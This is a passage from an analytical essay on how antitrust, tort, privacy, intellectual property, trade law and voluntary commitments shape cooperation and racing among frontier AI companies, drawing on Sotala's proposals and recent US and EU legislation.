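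The public statements don't establish whose account is correct. If OpenAI is right, the three researchers broke the kind of rules most companies have, and the company can keep working with outside evaluators under those rules. If the researchers are right, staff had a norm of speaking openly about safety, including to people outside the company, and managers overrode it when it became inconvenient.

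The letter also said that colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal before the dismissals. Sotala expected new workers to learn a field's norms from existing workers, which is harder if those workers are afraid to follow them. Avin had expected researchers to hold their employers to such norms, but an employer can dismiss the researchers.

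## Which laws push AI companies together, and which keep them apart?

Besides privacy law, Sotala lists codes of conduct, intellectual property law, antitrust law, tort law, and international agreements or tariffs as tools. Tort law can encourage companies to cooperate by making joint precautions cheaper than separate ones, but antitrust law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to slow down.

### Antitrust law

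Antitrust law, also called competition law, forbids competitors from making agreements that reduce competition. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 applies to foreign companies with customers in the EU, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. An informal understanding counts as an agreement, even if the companies never act on it.

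Companies can still defend an agreement that restricts competition, but they have to prove four things. It must bring a real improvement, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave some competition in the market. Hua and Belfield's analysis implies roughly this order, from the safest form of cooperation to the riskiest:

| Form of cooperation | Reason for the level of risk |
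|---|---|
| One company slows down on its own | There is no agreement |
| An independent body audits each company | Rivals learn nothing sensitive if the auditor keeps it confidential |
| Companies write open, voluntary safety standards | Anyone can take part and nobody has to comply |
| Companies share reports of past failures | Public reports are safe, but recent private ones may reveal how a system works |
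| Companies inspect each other's systems | They see a rival's unreleased technology, and an outsider could do the job |
| Companies agree to delay a release | They are limiting output, which the law treats as harmful in itself |

Suppose a company tells a rival that it will release a powerful model next month. The rival points out that criminals could misuse the model, and the two agree to delay the release for six months. Telling the rival the date is already risky, because the rival can adjust its own plans in response. The agreement is riskier, because a regulator could treat it as an infringement "by object", which means that nobody has to show that the delay did any harm.

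The companies would then need convincing evidence that the delay had prevented misuse, which is hard to measure. They would also have to show that no less restrictive method would have worked, but the first company could have sent its model to an outside body for review against published criteria. If the first company had listened to the rival and then decided alone to wait, the two would not have agreed to limit output, but revealing its plans could still have broken the law.

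Hua and Belfield give similar advice about OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that is close to AGI. They say each company should make such a promise on its own, without trying to persuade competitors to do the same. This is awkward for Sotala's proposal, because norms spread when people urge them on one another. Companies that would be careful if they expected their rivals to be careful can't ask those rivals for reassurance without legal risk.

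Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American law creates much the same difficulty. Anthropic had recently said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did too. US courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A pause is more likely to hold if companies make firm commitments, check on each other and penalize cheating, but these measures would also help a prosecutor prove that an illegal agreement existed.

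Safety may not be a legal defence either. The National Society of Professional Engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Sotala had offered engineering as his precedent for a safety culture, so the ruling is awkward for his argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

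AI companies cooperate within these limits. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

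According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026), its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) by February 2026. The Forum said its procedures protected intellectual property and complied with antitrust law, but gave no figures for how much each company had shared. No member has agreed to wait for another, which is the promise that matters most in a race.

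The Forum said in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) that it wants clearer legal protection for sharing information. In February, the US antitrust agencies had asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between businesses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

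In July, senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would let companies exchange information about serious AI risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first notified the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The bill covers risks including theft by hostile states, help with weapons, loss of human control and AI that improves itself.

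This would remove the main legal obstacle to a joint pause. The two companies in the earlier example could then sign a contract requiring any company that rushed to pay a careful rival 2. Rushing against a careful rival would yield 2 instead of 4, and testing against a hasty one would yield 2 instead of 0. Testing would be the better choice in both cases, and the government wouldn't need to fine anyone. However, the contract would not bind a company that refused to sign it, and the signatories would still have to detect cheating.

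The protection is also limited because companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. A cautious lawyer might therefore still advise against a pause. The Attorney General could also seek to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. Felstead would prefer a law that required developers to stop at specified capability levels, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring.

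### Tort liability

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one's conduct or product causes to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 4% chance of causing an accident that would cost other people 500. A new safety test would cost 18 to develop and would reduce the chance to 1%. A company that doesn't have to pay for accidents gains nothing from the test. A company that does have to pay saves 3% of 500, or 15, which is still less than the test costs. But if two liable companies with similar systems split the cost, each pays 9 and saves 15, so liability gives them a reason to cooperate on a test that neither would have developed alone.

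Following a shared standard can also help a company defend itself against a negligence claim. A company is liable for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care, and judges often look at what the rest of the industry does. A lax standard may not protect it, though. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court found tugboats at fault for lacking working radios, which would have warned their crews of a storm, even though radios were not yet customary on tugs.

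Liability can also discourage companies from sharing evidence of faults. If a company warns its rivals about a dangerous flaw, an injured person's lawyers may later obtain the warning and use it to show that the company knew about the flaw. Rivals that received the warning would also look worse if they failed to fix the flaw. The Schiff–Banks bill would not solve this problem, because it protects companies only from antitrust claims.

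VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a different approach: giving developers some protection from lawsuits if they disclose how they trained and specified their models. That would make disclosure safer for developers but also reduce the pressure on them to prevent harm. A narrower rule could keep safety reports out of court while leaving companies liable for accidents. US law already protects some confidential reports of medical errors in this way.

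The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts would have been able to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases to presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, objected that victims would still have to establish fault, and wanted developers of general-purpose AI to be liable regardless of fault. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

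Europeans will still be able to sue over defective AI under the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for harms such as injury and property damage, but victims generally have to show that the product was defective.

American legislators have proposed broader liability for AI developers. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Such actions are close to Sotala's example of an AI system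 that gets out of control. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Liability law cannot make a company pay more than it has. A developer that could lose at most $100 billion in court has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion than one costing $100 billion. Tort law therefore gives companies more reason to cooperate on preventing ordinary accidents than on preventing the catastrophes that worried Sotala.

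### Privacy law

Sotala thought privacy law might lead AI companies to cooperate on standards that would help them defend their systems' decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to contest significant decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement. A company that expects such challenges needs to be able to justify its system's decisions in court.

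Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have since strengthened the first two steps of this argument. In December 2023 the court ruled that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on its score. In February 2025 it ruled on the case of an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used personal data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

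The last step is much weaker, because a company can explain its own decisions without help from its competitors. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the Austrian ruling requires it to give the information only to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see, so rivals need not learn anything. The 2023 ruling gives lenders and credit agencies a reason to work together, but they are customers and suppliers, and Sotala was interested in cooperation between rivals.

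The pressure may also ease. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to clarify that a company may use a fully automated decision for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, loosened its own restrictions on automated decisions in 2025. Under both changes people could still contest the result, so companies would still need explanations.

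Privacy law also makes one kind of collaboration harder, because companies can't freely pool records about identifiable people. A commenter on *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* suggested getting around this with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Somebody asked for a more specific example and got no answer. Hua and Belfield considered standards for privacy-preserving machine learning and thought companies could usually write them together lawfully if the process was open and the standards were voluntary. So the law would permit the standards Sotala hoped for, even though the GDPR gives companies little reason to create them.

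### Intellectual property, codes and trade

A company with a patent can publish its invention and still charge others for using it. A trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public, which gives companies a reason not to share. Stronger patents might make AI companies more open, but much of what they want to protect is data, code and the internal settings of trained models, which are easier to keep secret than to patent.

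In 2026 the main dispute was over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. According to a summary of the antitrust bill by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The White House accused China of running such campaigns on an industrial scale, and Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

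A common threat gives American companies a reason to work together, but the evidence that they have is mixed. *Frontier Model Forum*, an article on the risks of relying on AI suppliers, cites a Bloomberg report from April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing evidence of distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says US companies were not collaborating to stop distillation. An alliance against Chinese competitors could also increase hostility between the two countries' developers and make the wider race more dangerous.

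Codes of conduct work mainly through reputation unless a law backs them. The EU's AI Act backs the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was published in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the Act imposes duties on them either way, and signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The EU code is probably the closest to what Sotala wanted from a code, since it gives competitors a common set of safety practices and a practical reason to adopt them.

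Tariffs could in principle reward careful developers, if governments taxed AI products from companies that ignored an agreed safety standard. But the trade measures that matter most in practice are US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, which are meant to protect the United States' lead and security. Chinese companies can't earn access by being careful. The restrictions are also hard to enforce. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of its chips to China, as Hashim and colleagues report.

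International agreements have so far done little to restrain an AI race. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets states exempt national security activities. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding statement.

### Who should move first?

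Shah wanted researchers to write voluntary rules that governments might later turn into law. Sotala replied that voluntary rules fail when everyone has an incentive to break them. Companies and governments have since tried voluntary rules several times.

The most demanding request came in 2023, when an open letter with tens of thousands of signatures called on laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Felstead notes that none did, and he thinks this was because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

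Companies have more often kept promises that demanded less of them. From July 2023, sixteen companies made commitments to the White House, including on testing, security and sharing information. Researchers later scored the companies' public conduct and gave them just over half of the available points on average, but only 17% for protecting their model weights. That low score may partly reflect the good reasons companies have not to describe their security in public.

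At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies also promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Several missed the February 2025 deadline, but most of the leading American developers published one. These frameworks can include exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety policy that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is the incentive Sotala had described.

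Shah was nevertheless right about how rules might develop. In 2025, California turned the voluntary frameworks into a legal duty by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Because legislators could build on documents that companies had already written, the law was less likely to target the wrong problems. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements this law to affect AI policy elsewhere in the US and abroad.

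The California law still lets each company decide how strict its framework is and weaken it later, as long as it publishes its reasons. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. The SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Limiting that growth is the voluntary commitment that competitors have the strongest incentive to break, and the one that no legislature has yet made law.
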